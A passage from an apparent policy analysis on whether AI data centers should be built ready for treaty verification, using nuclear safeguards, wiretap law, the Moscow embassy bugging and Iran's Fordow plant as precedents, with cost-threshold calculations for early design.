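They also advise preparing the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. That is a good argument for prototypes and test sites, which engineers can revise cheaply, but a weaker one for putting equipment into commercial data centers. They think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, so a spare room in a Texas data center would probably not bring an agreement much closer.

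The usual reply is to separate passive provisions, such as spare floor space, empty conduits, walls and accessible stretches of cable, from installed equipment, such as meters, taps, cameras and the audit room's computers. A meter may not suit the next generation of racks, but an empty conduit can take whatever cable is eventually needed. If there is never a treaty, the operator can use the spare floor space to store parts.

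This answers most of the objection, though some passive provisions still require the designer to guess the treaty's terms. Walls between halls, for example, are most useful if the treaty leaves some halls closed to inspectors. Reserving power can also mean losing revenue, because the 300 kilowatts that three audit racks might need could supply three racks of paying work instead. The operator could run those racks until a treaty took effect and then switch them off. Any provision that delayed construction would be much harder to justify than a few empty pipes.

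### Nearly six years of argument over wiretaps

The United States has already required one industry to build in access for outsiders. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 made telephone companies design their networks to allow court-authorized wiretaps. Their switches had to be able to collect the content of a suspect's calls, along with details identifying those calls, and deliver both to the authorities.

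Congress treated old and new equipment differently. Under *Title 47* of the U.S. Code, a company did not have to modify equipment installed by January 1, 1995, unless the government agreed to pay the reasonable costs. The exemption ended when the company replaced the equipment or upgraded it significantly. Congress authorized $500 million for the older equipment. Companies generally had to pay for newer equipment, and the regulator later declined to create a national surcharge to recover the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*.

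By 2006, the FBI had spent about $450 million on software licenses, which it bought in bulk from the manufacturers, according to an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006). Five landline companies told the auditors that 1,624 of their 4,135 older switches (39 percent) complied with the law, compared with all 1,285 of the newer ones.

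The gap is weaker support for designing access in from the start than it appears, because it partly reflects who was paying. Several of the companies said they were waiting for federal money before finishing the older switches. One had prepared all 634 of its older switches, and another had prepared none of its 1,900. The figures are also uncertain. The FBI's own estimate for landline switches across the country was only 10 to 20 percent, and the auditors could not confirm it.

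The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the argument over technical standards was the main cause of delay. The FBI set out what it wanted in June 1996. An industry group published its own standard in December 1997, and the Justice Department complained that nine capabilities were missing. The regulator ordered companies to provide six of them in August 1999. A court sent four back for reconsideration a year later, and the regulator reaffirmed all six only in April 2002. Meanwhile, companies had started selling new services, and some introduced push-to-talk calling without any way to tap it.

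The CALEA dispute took place within one country, under a law already in force. Two rival governments with no treaty would have even less guidance on what to build. The dispute therefore supports waiting before installing equipment, but it is much less relevant to leaving room for it, because the disagreement was over what the switches had to do.

### Whether a spy could use the verifier's route

Daley worries mainly that information a verifier needs may also be worth stealing. He draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access that reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses to exploit in a later war. Daley thinks AI makes the problem worse, since better analysis helps verifiers find more violations but also helps rivals extract more secrets from the same records. For example, a rival could use a power meter that detects training runs to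 learn when a run started. Rivals who learn little from a recording today might also learn more from it in five years.

CALEA is a cautionary example. In October 2024, news outlets reported that Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone and internet companies. In November, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that hackers linked to China had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics (FBI and CISA 2024). The hackers had also copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

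It is less clear that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. According to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official said that the hackers had accessed those systems but had not necessarily entered through them in every case. At two of the companies, they had explored other parts of the network before moving into the CALEA system. Fortune (2024) also reported that officials thought the hackers wanted broad access to Americans' information. As of January 2025, the hackers' methods and the specific systems they had targeted were still not public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025).

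The break-ins suggest that a system built for official access holds information spies badly want, and that a spy already inside the network may be able to reach it. Critics of built-in access go too far if they say that CALEA caused the break-ins. Nextgov also reported that many of the breached systems did not properly log their devices' activity. American and allied agencies afterward advised companies to manage their equipment over a completely isolated network, which would be sensible for verification equipment too.

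Cankaya's data center taps would reveal less than wiretaps because they would send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, which are of little use to a thief. But the operator would have to keep the traffic itself for the audit room, and that archive would be a new target even if every tap worked perfectly. A spy who got into it could read customers' questions and the model's answers.

A more optimistic article in Lawfare argues that cryptographic techniques could let the United States and China verify each other's compliance without revealing secrets, which would be better than sending people to look at sensitive equipment. These techniques may eventually work for computations, but they do less to keep a camera in a data hall from revealing secrets.

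Empty rooms and conduits are much less risky than live equipment because they have no software to hack or data to steal. However, someone inside the building could pull an unauthorized cable through a spare conduit, and bringing every outside fiber into one or two rooms gives a saboteur an obvious place to cut. Guards, seals and separate fiber routes can address most of these physical risks, and the operator can keep the detailed drawings on site.

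Live verification equipment is harder to justify before a treaty. It can leak information as soon as it is on, and it provides no assurance without a verifier. Pilots are an exception because they are meant to find leaks, and they don't have to run on a company's most valuable models.

### Taps on encrypted traffic

Strong security can make verification harder. Security Level 5 is the strictest tier of a scheme for protecting AI models from theft, and is meant to stop even the most capable states. Cankaya reports that participants in the Berkeley workshop found possible conflicts between network taps and the Level 5 requirements for encrypted traffic. They discussed workarounds, which he does not describe. They also stressed that verification equipment must not give attackers new ways in, and that people easily underestimate what a great power's hackers can do.

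If servers encrypt everything they send each other, a tap on the cable records only scrambled data. The tap can still hash this data, but the audit room can't read the requests, so it can't re-run them.

One way around this is to put the tap where traffic is already decrypted, as Cankaya and colleagues do for requests from outside. But inside a cluster, this would create readable traffic in places where a strict security standard might forbid it.

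The other way is to tap the encrypted traffic and have the operator give the audit room the keys for any stretch the verifier selects. If the keys change often, each one decrypts only a little traffic. The operator would also have to hand over a hash of each key when it is used, because a hash of the encrypted data alone would not be enough. Some common encryption methods let a cheat prepare encrypted data that decrypts to different messages with different keys.

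The second approach seems to fit strict security better, but it needs a trustworthy way to store and release keys. The first needs a guarded space wherever decryption happens, while the second can use taps along ordinary cable runs. An operator that builds for one approach now could find that its security team later requires the other.

### Mayak's plutonium store

The United States and Russia planned and largely built a store for plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads at Russia's Mayak nuclear complex in the Urals while they were still arguing about how to monitor it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian officials said that a lack of secure storage might slow the dismantling of nuclear warheads. The US Defense Department agreed in 1992 to help design the store and in 1993 to help build it.

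According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the plan was for two buildings holding 50,000 containers. The United States intended to pay half the cost, up to about $275 million. But Russia couldn't pay its share, and by 1999 the Pentagon expected to cover about 90 percent of the cost of a single building for 25,000 containers. The American bill had risen to $413 million, and the opening had slipped by almost three years. The cost to the United States for each container space had tripled:

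$275 million / 50,000 = $5,500

$413 million / 25,000 ≈ $16,500

(Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, later put the price at $412 million and said the United States had paid half. GAO worked from the Pentagon's estimates, so its figure for the American share seems more reliable.) Russian officials also asked for extras, and the Pentagon refused to pay about $76 million for items that included a garage, a car wash and a bus station.

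The monitoring terms lagged well behind construction. In January 1996, Russia's atomic energy minister said that the site would have joint accounting and transparency measures, but the two sides did not start negotiating the details until October 1997. Congress then withheld that fiscal year's money for Mayak until the two sides had an agreement that included transparency. By February 1999 they had a partial draft, and crews had already put up part of the building.

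The draft gave American monitors considerable access. They could visit six times a year and download data from the sensors that identified, scanned and tracked each container on its way in. Once a year they could choose up to 120 storage shafts at random, about 4 percent of the total. They could check the tags on the containers in those shafts and scan one container from each. Russia would also pledge not to remove material, except in an emergency, without first agreeing on ways to show that the material would not go back into weapons.

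Much of this relied on sensors and records that the Russians would use for their own bookkeeping. That is a good model for a data center, where the operator would want a power meter or an entrance log even if no treaty followed.

The talks got stuck on where the plutonium came from. The Americans wanted proof that it came from dismantled warheads, which would show that Russia was reducing its arsenal. Russian negotiators accepted measurements showing that the plutonium was weapons-grade, but they refused to let the Americans measure its shape. They planned to reshape every piece at another plant before sending it to Mayak, and they would not allow measurements at that other plant. They said the information was sensitive and that the United States was not paying for any work there.

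The project also became unpopular in Russia. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Excess plutonium problems* (2005) describes members of parliament who said the site was vulnerable to attack, and local people who thought the United States was shipping its own plutonium there. Most agreements about the building were kept from the public because of rumors that Washington was taking control of Russia's nuclear forces. A data center advertised as ready for foreign inspectors could attract similar suspicion, even if the only preparation was empty conduits.

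Builders finished the store in December 2003, but it took in no plutonium until 2006. NTI's *Mayak Production Association* says that loading began after the two governments resolved their disagreements over transparency, access and liability. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006) suggested at the time that the United States might instead have given up on those issues because it cared more about secure storage. It is therefore unclear how much of the draft monitoring plan ever took effect.

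The building also holds less than it was designed to. According to Bellona, Russia's atomic energy minister told the Americans in 2003 that it would store only 25 tonnes of plutonium and no uranium, about a quarter of its capacity. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) puts the amount stored there at 25 tons, which Russia has committed not to use for weapons. The money was not wasted, since it helped put a large amount of plutonium into a purpose-built store, but the United States paid more than planned for half the space and may have got less monitoring than it wanted.

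A verification-ready data center would risk much less money. Mayak's store had no other purpose, but a data center can earn money even if inspectors never come, and only the added provisions would sit idle. The dispute over the reshaping plant is more worrying for supporters of early design. A verifier could have excellent access to a data center and still not know how a model was trained if the operator trained it in another building and refused to let anyone in.

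## How much money and time early design saves

An operator that prepares a data center for inspection spends money now to avoid a larger expense that it may never face. Nuclear engineers have faced the same choice for decades, and they have strong opinions about it but surprisingly few figures.

### What the nuclear figures show

The accounts of Rokkasho and Olkiluoto 3 describe costly or awkward late changes but don't say how much they cost. Supporters of early design usually cite a general figure for when a project's costs become fixed. Bjornard and colleagues' 2010 report reproduces a US Department of Energy chart of life-cycle cost, which is everything a facility's owner spends over its whole life. In the chart, the project team has committed about 70 percent of that cost by the end of conceptual design. A year earlier, Bjornard and colleagues put the share at 70 to 80 percent and noted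 that conceptual design itself often costs only about 8 percent.

These percentages describe large engineering projects in general. They show why changing plans late is expensive, but not what a safeguards retrofit costs, and adding a wall bracket or an empty conduit commits almost none of a plant's budget. The 2010 report says early design avoids costly retrofits but gives no dollar figure for the savings.

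The 70 percent also fits data centers badly, because so much of the money goes into equipment that soon wears out or becomes obsolete. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, cites estimates that computing equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of an AI data center's capital cost, and assumes that operators replace the chips every four years. An operator that replaced all its computing equipment on that schedule would buy it three times in twelve years. At constant prices, the building with its power and cooling would then account for only about 8 to 13 percent of capital spending. The building still limits which chips will fit, as Meta discovered at Temple, but its designers commit far less of the budget than a reactor's designers do.

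Retrofits raised the capital cost of early American nuclear plants by about 28 percent on average, according to What is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power*. Regulation accounted for 62 percent of that increase, including 12 percent that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the rest came from the owners' own improvements. Retrofits that regulators required therefore added about 17 percent to a plant's capital cost.

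These expensive changes were for safety and better operation, and early planning could not have avoided all of them. Engineers added many of the features because of things that went wrong after the plants opened, which the designers of the first reactors couldn't have planned for. Data center designers have much the same problem, because the treaty has not been written yet.

An attempt to price early design directly comes from physical security, meaning the guards, barriers and alarms that protect a reactor. Nelson, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Security by Design Business Case Development*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, estimate that a reactor designer could avoid $14 million in liability on a $1 billion project. They start from an average cost overrun of 98 percent on past American reactors. They hold designers responsible for up to 72.9 percent of design changes, and they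 assume that 1 percent of this concerns security:

$1 billion × 1.98 × 0.729 × 0.01 ≈ $14 million

The 1 percent is a guess, which Nelson and colleagues describe as conservative. A bigger problem is that they apply the designers' share to the project's whole final cost, when only the overrun is at issue. Correcting this halves the answer:

$1 billion × 0.98 × 0.729 × 0.01 ≈ $7 million

Even the $7 million figure rests on the assumption that design changes caused the entire overrun. Nelson and colleagues also cite research finding that the effect of design changes was 2.1 to 21.5 percent of construction costs in well-managed projects. At the top of that range, the same method gives a saving of less than $2 million. The saving could be larger, though, because Nelson and colleagues leave out the cost of repairing the security defects themselves. Applying any of these numbers to a data center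 would be unwise.

Their staffing figures are more useful because they come from people who run plants. Security costs $22 million to $27 million a year at a plant with one reactor and $25 million to $35 million at a plant with two, so a second reactor behind the same fence adds fairly little. Labor can be up to half of the total. Operators say a single guard post costs $500,000, presumably per year, which is plausible if each post takes about five people to staff around the clock.

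A good floor plan could keep saving money for as long as inspections continue. The verification-ready version of the hypothetical four-hall building needed seven fewer guard posts than the ordinary version, which would save $3.5 million a year at that price per post. A retrofit can get some of these savings too, because an operator can lock a side door in an old building and send everyone to the front.

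### Who pays and who benefits

The life-cycle comparison that Bjornard and colleagues recommend works only if the owner counts the IAEA's costs as well as its own, and they admit that owners have no motivation to do so. STUK and FANC see a similar problem behind late design declarations. Waiting for the deadline can look cheaper in the short term to an operator that knows little about safeguards.

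Seward, Wood and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of a Business Case for Safeguards by Design*, examined designers' economic incentives because safeguards by design depends on designers adopting it. Designers at the IAEA's 2008 workshop supported the idea but wanted figures showing that it would reduce overall costs, according to Hebditch, Third and colleagues (2010), in *International Development of Safeguards and Security by Design of Nuclear Facilities*.

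The American case is the closest to that of an AI data center today. The IAEA is unlikely to select any given US plant, so Hebditch and colleagues expect that some designers and operators will not want to pay in advance for inspections that may never happen. Their reluctance is reasonable if the probability of inspection is small enough, and how small it has to be depends on the two costs.

### When preparation pays

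Let d be the cost of preparing a building, including the cost of any delay to its opening. Let c be the cost of installing monitoring equipment in a prepared building, and let r be the extra cost of installing the same equipment in an unprepared one. Finally, let p be the probability that a treaty comes and requires that equipment. Ignoring discounting, the expected costs are

prepared building: d + p × c

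unprepared building: p × (c + r)

Preparation is cheaper when d is less than p × r, which means

p > d / r

The price of the monitoring equipment, c, cancels out of the comparison because, if the treaty comes, the operator pays it whether or not the building was prepared. The case for preparing the building therefore depends on how much harder the tap is to install without preparation, not on the tap's price.

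Cankaya estimates that fiber and transceivers that work with taps cost about 0.1 percent of a data center's cost when ordered new and 1 percent as a later replacement, which puts the threshold at 10 percent. For an operator that was going to buy suitable fiber anyway, d is almost zero, so it should buy the fiber.

It is easy to overestimate p, because it is narrower than the chance of a treaty. The treaty also has to cover this building while it is still in use, and the rules have to call for this particular provision. Suppose that a treaty has a 20 percent chance of arriving in time, that it has an even chance of covering the building, and that the provision has an even chance of suiting the rules. Then

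p = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%

(All three numbers are invented.) Someone who thinks a treaty is fairly likely could still reasonably leave out a room that only one kind of treaty would need.

Discounting raises the threshold further, because the preparation costs money today and the retrofit might be years away. At 6 percent a year after inflation, the rate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use for large technology companies, a dollar spent in ten years is worth about 56 cents today, so a threshold of 6 percent would rise to about 11 percent.

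The formula also assumes that the same party pays both d and r. If governments paid to retrofit older buildings, as the United States did for many older telephone switches, an operator's own r could be close to zero. The operator would then have no financial reason to prepare, even where preparing would cost less in total. A developer may also lease its building to another company, which would bear much of the cost of a later shutdown.

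### What a lost day costs

Lost time could account for most of r. Parts and labor for a retrofit might cost a few million dollars, but a large AI data center earns that much in a day or less.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of an illustrative 100-megawatt AI data center, mainly to compare countries as places to build one. They value the American version at roughly $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late would reduce that value by $543 million, a larger loss than if electricity prices doubled ($441 million) or the owner lost typical state tax breaks ($338 million). A three-month delay would cost $178 million. Delays reduce the value because the owner receives revenue later and any money already tied up in construction earns nothing in the meantime.

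They call these results tentative. Many of the real figures are company secrets, and the revenue rests on assumptions such as an initial rental price of $10 an hour for each of Nvidia's GB200 units. The model also handles money in whole years, so its losses don't rise smoothly with the length of the delay. Three months works out at almost $2 million a day, a full year at about $1.5 million. Rounding the yearly loss down to $500 million gives a cautious figure:

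$500 million / 365 ≈ $1.4 million a day

Suppose that preparing the 100-megawatt site causes no delay and costs $5 million, an assumed but modest figure for a site this size. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the land might cost $61 million, or about 1 percent of the capital cost, so the preparation would cost less than 0.1 percent of the capital cost.

Suppose also that a retrofit would keep an unprepared site closed for 60 days longer than a prepared one. Counting only the lost time, r is about $82 million, and the threshold is

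p > $5 million / $82 million ≈ 6%

If the difference is only seven days, r is about $9.6 million, and the threshold is

p > $5 million / $9.6 million ≈ 52%

Even someone who doubts that a treaty will come could sensibly pay for the preparation if the shutdown would be the longer one. For the shorter shutdown, the preparation would be worth paying for only if a treaty that requires these provisions is more likely than not.

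Only the days that preparation saves count toward r. If a prepared site also had to close for three days while crews connected the equipment, preparation would save only four days of a seven-day retrofit closure, and the threshold would rise to about 91 percent.

The Carnegie estimate applies only roughly to shutdowns, because it concerns data centers that open late. An owner that expects a delay can often put off buying the chips, which usually arrive near the end of construction, and the revenue comes in later. When a running data center shuts down, the owner has already paid for the chips, which lose value while idle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that their site would earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reached full capacity, or about $6.6 million a day. Switching it off would save little, since electricity is less than 5 percent of revenue under their main assumptions.

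A shutdown soon after opening could therefore cost almost five times the late-opening figure. But the gap narrows as the chips age and rental prices fall. Monthly revenue could drop into the tens of millions of dollars before the operator replaces the chips, and at $30 million a month, a lost day costs about $1 million. The threshold therefore depends on when the treaty arrives as well as on how long the work takes.

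| Extra shutdown in an unprepared site | Cost of a lost day | Threshold if preparation costs $5 million | Threshold if it also delays opening by 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $1.4 million | 52% | Never pays |
| 7 days | $6.6 million | 11% | About 100% |
| 60 days | $1.4 million | 6% | 56% |
| 60 days | $6.6 million | 1.3% | 12% |

The last column shows how quickly a construction delay can ruin the case for early design. Thirty days at $1.4 million a day adds about $41 million to d, more than eight times the $5 million assumed for the preparation. Even a four-day delay would cost more than the preparation. Unlike the retrofit, the delay costs money even if there is never a treaty.

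Extra construction work delays the opening only if later steps depend on it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data center takes about 30 months to start operating if it waits for a grid connection, and 18 months if it starts on its own gas generators. Crews at a site waiting for the grid may be able to build an extra wall without delaying the opening, but at a site rushing to start on generators, the same wall could delay installing the first racks.

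Faster approval could also cover the cost of preparing a data center for verification. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest fast-track reviews for data centers that meet conditions such as using clean energy. A government could add readiness for verification to those conditions. Opening a week earlier would be worth about $9.6 million on the same rough arithmetic, almost twice the assumed cost of the preparation.

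Retrofitting a site hall by hall doesn't reduce the total computing lost, since closing each of ten equal halls for a week loses as much computing as closing the whole site for a week. Working in stages helps because the operator can keep urgent work running and can wait until each hall is due for new chips, when r may fall to the price of parts and labor. This is the best financial argument for retrofitting, but it works only if the treaty allows enough time. If verifiers have to be in place within three months, an operator whose chips are a year old will have to stop profitable work.

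### What to build now and what to leave

The cheapest provisions are worth making even if a treaty is unlikely. They include empty conduits through walls and floors, an accessible stretch of cable between the batteries and the racks, and a small number of entrances for outside fiber. The designer can also put the freight door where there is room for a portal beside it, which may cost nothing if the site plan isn't fixed yet. If all of these provisions together cost $200,000 and save three days of shutdown, the expected savings exceed the cost when the chance of a treaty is above about 5 percent, assuming a day of shutdown costs $1.4 million. At $6.6 million a day, the threshold is about 1 percent.

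These provisions also suit many possible treaty rules, so p stays closer to the chance of any treaty. Nelson and colleagues cite case studies in which flexible design raised the expected value of complex projects by up to 80 percent, though typical gains were smaller and the projects were not data centers.

Solid walls between halls, separate corridors and separate cooling are harder to judge. They could easily cost millions of dollars, and the spare chillers alone could increase the number of chillers by a third. But cutting a new corridor through a working data center might close several halls for weeks. An owner that plans to rent halls to competing companies may want much of this separation anyway, and then only the remaining cost counts toward d. If a building has a single tenant and contains only AI chips, a treaty might well cover every hall, so the separation probably isn't worth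 including unless it costs very little.

Leaving power unused for an audit room is a poor investment almost regardless of how likely the room is to be needed. Three racks need 300 kilowatts, which is 0.3 percent of a 100-megawatt site's supply. At the site's initial revenue, that power would earn about $600,000 a month, or $7 million in the first year. Reserving the floor space is much cheaper, particularly in a corner that liquid cooling can reach.

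Operators should also wait to buy the monitoring equipment itself. In a prepared building, a camera, meter or tap costs about the same to install later as now, so r is close to zero and buying early isn't worthwhile at any value of p. If the equipment has to match the chips, operators might also have to replace it every four years even while nobody is reading it yet. Shielding for the audit room should wait too, because engineers don't yet know how large the power filters will be. Operators should also leave out or redesign anything that would delay the opening by more than a few days.

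These judgments are most sensitive to the number of days of shutdown that preparation saves. Raising that number from seven to 60 cuts the threshold by a factor of almost nine, which is more than the difference between the low and high estimates of what a lost day costs. A long construction delay matters just as much, but a designer can foresee it and drop the feature that causes it. Experiments cannot determine the value of p.

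Engineers could measure how many days the work takes fairly cheaply. While two similar halls, one prepared and one ordinary, were closed for new chips, crews could fit the same taps, meters and cable filters in each and record how long it took. The pilots by Amodo and Lucid cover one rack and two servers, so engineers will learn little from them about how long it takes to move a row of racks or drain a cooling loop. A trial on a whole hall would also show which jobs crews can do while the racks are running, and those jobs would add almost nothing to r.

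## Whether early design makes cheating harder

Saving days of shutdown matters little if later inspections can't catch a state determined to cheat. Supporters of early design think a building planned for inspection is also harder to cheat in, because inspectors can look at it while the walls and trenches are still open. Skeptics reply that the host state controls the construction and can always put what it wants to hide in an undeclared building.

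### What inspectors can see before the walls close

Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing design information verification from nuclear inspectors. Visits during construction would help ensure that an AI data center has no hidden room for an undeclared cluster. They list this among 15 supplementary measures, which are either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade even if inspectors do everything well. But they add that evading a weak measure can expose a cheat to a stronger one. For example, a cheat would have to use builders to make a concealed room, and any of them might reveal it.

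A room hiding 2,000 AI chips could be small. At 72 chips to a rack, they would fill 28 racks. Assuming each rack takes up 3 square meters, including its share of the aisles, the room would need about 85 square meters, roughly a third of a tennis court. The chips would also draw at least 2.8 megawatts and give off as much heat. A power meter accurate to 1 percent would detect that load on a 100-megawatt site but not on a gigawatt campus, where the verifier would depend much more on knowing the building.

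Baker considers where an operator could hide chips at a declared data center. In the declared server rooms, inspectors would count the chips and check the identifiers on some of them. In areas that supposedly contain no chips, they would look around, use equipment that detects chips, and leave cameras. To find secret rooms, they would check the design on site, install cameras and microphones that could pick up later building work, and watch for new construction by satellite. An operator might also move chips from room to room ahead of the inspectors, so some inspectors would stand at the exits and check whatever comes out.

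Baker's list does not cover hidden power supplies or cables. The following table's entries for those, and all its estimates of effort, are inferences from how crews build data centers.

| What the operator might hide | What inspectors can check during construction | What they can still check afterward | Effort afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A room | Whether foundations, floors and walls match the drawings | Whether inside and outside measurements agree, and whether any pipe or duct leads somewhere unexplained | Moderate: days of measuring, and opening a few walls |
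| A power supply | How many feeds leave the substation and generators, and where each one ends | Whether the metered loads add up to the total supply | Low for big loads, high for loads within the meters' margin of error |
| A data cable | Every trench, duct and wall opening before crews fill or seal it | The visible cable runs, and a sample of the buried ones | High: an idle fiber gives off nothing to detect, so someone has to dig |

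During construction, inspectors mostly need to be there on the right day. Two inspectors who stayed for an entire eleven-month project would work 22 person-months. Staffing two guard posts around the clock takes ten people, or 120 person-months a year, so watching the construction would take much less labor. Two inspectors may be far too few, though.

Inspectors would photograph the trenches and scan the rooms, and later inspectors would compare the site with this baseline. That works well in a nuclear plant, where walls and pipes rarely change. But a data center's operator replaces racks every few years, often along with the power and cooling equipment, and could hide a new cable during this legitimate work. The baseline would stay useful only if the operator declared every refit and inspectors came back to record it.

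Before a treaty exists, no inspectors can record the construction. An operator could take its own photographs and give an outside party a hash of the files. Inspectors could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the photographs since then, but it would not show whether the operator had photographed every trench.

### The American embassy in Moscow

In 1979 the United States started work on a new embassy complex in Moscow, using Soviet workers and materials. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) describes how Soviet factories made the precast concrete parts for the main office building without American supervision. At the site, 20 to 30 US Navy construction specialists watched 600 to 800 Soviet laborers. The Americans installed cameras and perimeter sensors, but "mishaps" soon disabled them. The American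 blueprints named almost every office, so the builders knew which rooms were sensitive.

The builders filled the structure with listening devices. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012), they turned lengths of reinforcing steel into transmitters and mixed wrenches, pipes and loose electronic parts into the concrete to confuse scanners and metal detectors.

The United States had warnings as early as 1979, but its intelligence agencies believed they could neutralize any bugs they found. Work continued until August 1985, when the building was 65 percent complete. The committee recommended demolishing it and writing off the $23 million already spent. The State Department later estimated that demolition and rebuilding would cost $270 million. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990) warned that this estimate might be too low.

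In December 1991, the head of the KGB gave the American ambassador the plans of the bugging system in the new US embassy building in Moscow. The ambassador replied that if he tried to use the building, people would believe the KGB had left a quarter of the bugs out of the plans. A verifier that had caught a data center operator cheating would similarly doubt that the operator's corrected drawings were complete.

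Contractors with top secret clearance eventually demolished the top floors and built new ones, using materials that armed American guards had escorted into Russia. The lower floors, which might still have contained listening devices, housed public and low-security business. The building opened in 2000 and cost the United States more than $370 million.

Closer supervision might have prevented much of this. At the Soviet Union's own embassy in Washington, which was being built at the time, about 30 Soviet staff supervised an average of 100 American workers. That is about one supervisor for every three workers, compared with one for every 20 to 40 in Moscow. The Soviet staff allowed only concrete poured on the site, inspected all materials before use, and frequently stopped work when they had questions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence does not say whether this kept American bugs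 out. Matching the Soviet ratio at an AI data center with a hypothetical 1,000 construction workers would take 300 inspectors, ten times as many as the INF Treaty allowed at a missile plant.

Stopping work would also cost nearly $10 million a week at a 100-megawatt site. The Americans in Moscow were unwilling to put security ahead of the construction schedule, and a company racing to bring AI chips online would probably be even less willing.

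Prefabricated data halls raise the same problem as the precast concrete, because an inspector who watched only the building site would miss anything added to the halls at the factory.

However, a microphone in a steel bar uses almost no power, while a room of AI chips uses megawatts. The embassy is therefore a better warning about small things, such as a concealed cable or a transmitter in the audit room, than about hidden clusters. It also suggests that the operator and the verifier could build the audit room together, from materials both have inspected, without having to trust the rest of the building to the same degree.

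### Iran and the plant at Fordow

Inspectors can watch construction only if they know it is happening. In 2003, Iran accepted modified Code 3.1, the IAEA's rule that states must declare a nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it. On March 29, 2007, Iran told the IAEA that it had suspended the rule, which its parliament had not ratified. Iran said it would return to the 1976 version, which normally requires design information 180 days before nuclear material first arrives. The next day, the IAEA asked Iran to reconsider.

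On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant. Western governments publicly revealed the plant, at Fordow near Qom, the same month. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran said that it had chosen the site in the second half of 2007 as a backup in case of a military attack on its main plant, and that it expected to start operating there in 2011.

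Iran's letter was probably early under the 1976 rule, since the deadline would have fallen around mid-2010 or later, but it was about two years late under the modified rule. The IAEA held that the modified rule still applied and that Iran had breached it. The Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iran Did Not Meet Safeguards Obligations at Qom* describes the loophole that the IAEA refused to allow, in which a state could build in secret and, if anyone found out, say that notice was not yet due.

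An AI treaty with a similar deadline would leave a similar loophole. If operators had to declare a building 180 days before delivery, one built as fast as the QTS building in Iowa would already have its frame in place by the deadline.

Over two days in late October 2009, Iran let inspectors into every part of the unfinished plant at Fordow, which was meant to hold about 3,000 centrifuges but did not yet have any. The inspectors photographed the piping, took environmental samples, and confirmed that the plant matched the design information Iran had submitted eight days earlier.

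The inspectors could not confirm the plant's history in the same way. Commercial satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments said that design work had begun in 2006. The IAEA asked to see the original engineering drawings and to meet the project manager and the designers. Although the inspectors had found nothing wrong with the building, the IAEA concluded that the late declaration had reduced its confidence that Iran was not building other secret plants.

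Having a design on file was useful later, once inspections at Fordow had become regular. International Crisis Group quotes an IAEA report that Iran had made a substantial change there, related to producing highly enriched uranium, without advance notice. The IAEA then inspected the plant more often and more intensively. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization called the report incorrect. The case supports keeping a baseline design, but only for a plant that inspectors already know about.

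A declaration is also of little use if nobody can follow it up. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel and the United States began a 12-day bombing campaign that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025. Its foreign ministry blames the attacks for the impasse and says cooperation will not improve while the present situation lasts, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026).

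Iran said it built Fordow because it feared an attack, and the same reason could apply to data centers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use declarations of large AI clusters to choose military targets. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

### Cheating inside a declared site or outside it

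A cheat inside a declared data center already has power, cooling, fiber and staff, and some of the electricity use and network traffic can pass as ordinary business, but the site is inspected. A cheat who builds a secret site avoids inspectors but has to pay for all of this again, keep the builders quiet and find chips that nobody is tracking.

Guarded portals make it harder to take chips from declared data centers, but Baker lists several other ways to get them. A chip factory could report less than it makes, run undeclared machines or be secret itself. Someone could also steal chips in transit or pretend to have destroyed old ones.

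Some improvement inside declared buildings may therefore only drive cheating out of them. Suppose inspectors would catch a violation 20 percent of the time in an ordinary building and 60 percent of the time in a prepared one, while the search for secret sites succeeds 40 percent of the time. (These are invented numbers.) A cheat picks whichever route is safer, so the gain from preparing the buildings is

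min(60%, 40%) − min(20%, 40%) = 20 percentage points

The cheater's risk of being caught doubles, from 20 to 40 percent. That gain is only half of what we would expect from the change inside the buildings.

Baker and colleagues note that this reasoning ignores practical considerations such as cost, which could lead a cheat to accept a greater risk of discovery. They also expect a hidden data center to need more accomplices than an ordinary one, which would create more potential informers. Some states might decide that a secret site was not worth the trouble, in which case preparing the buildings would have prevented the violation.

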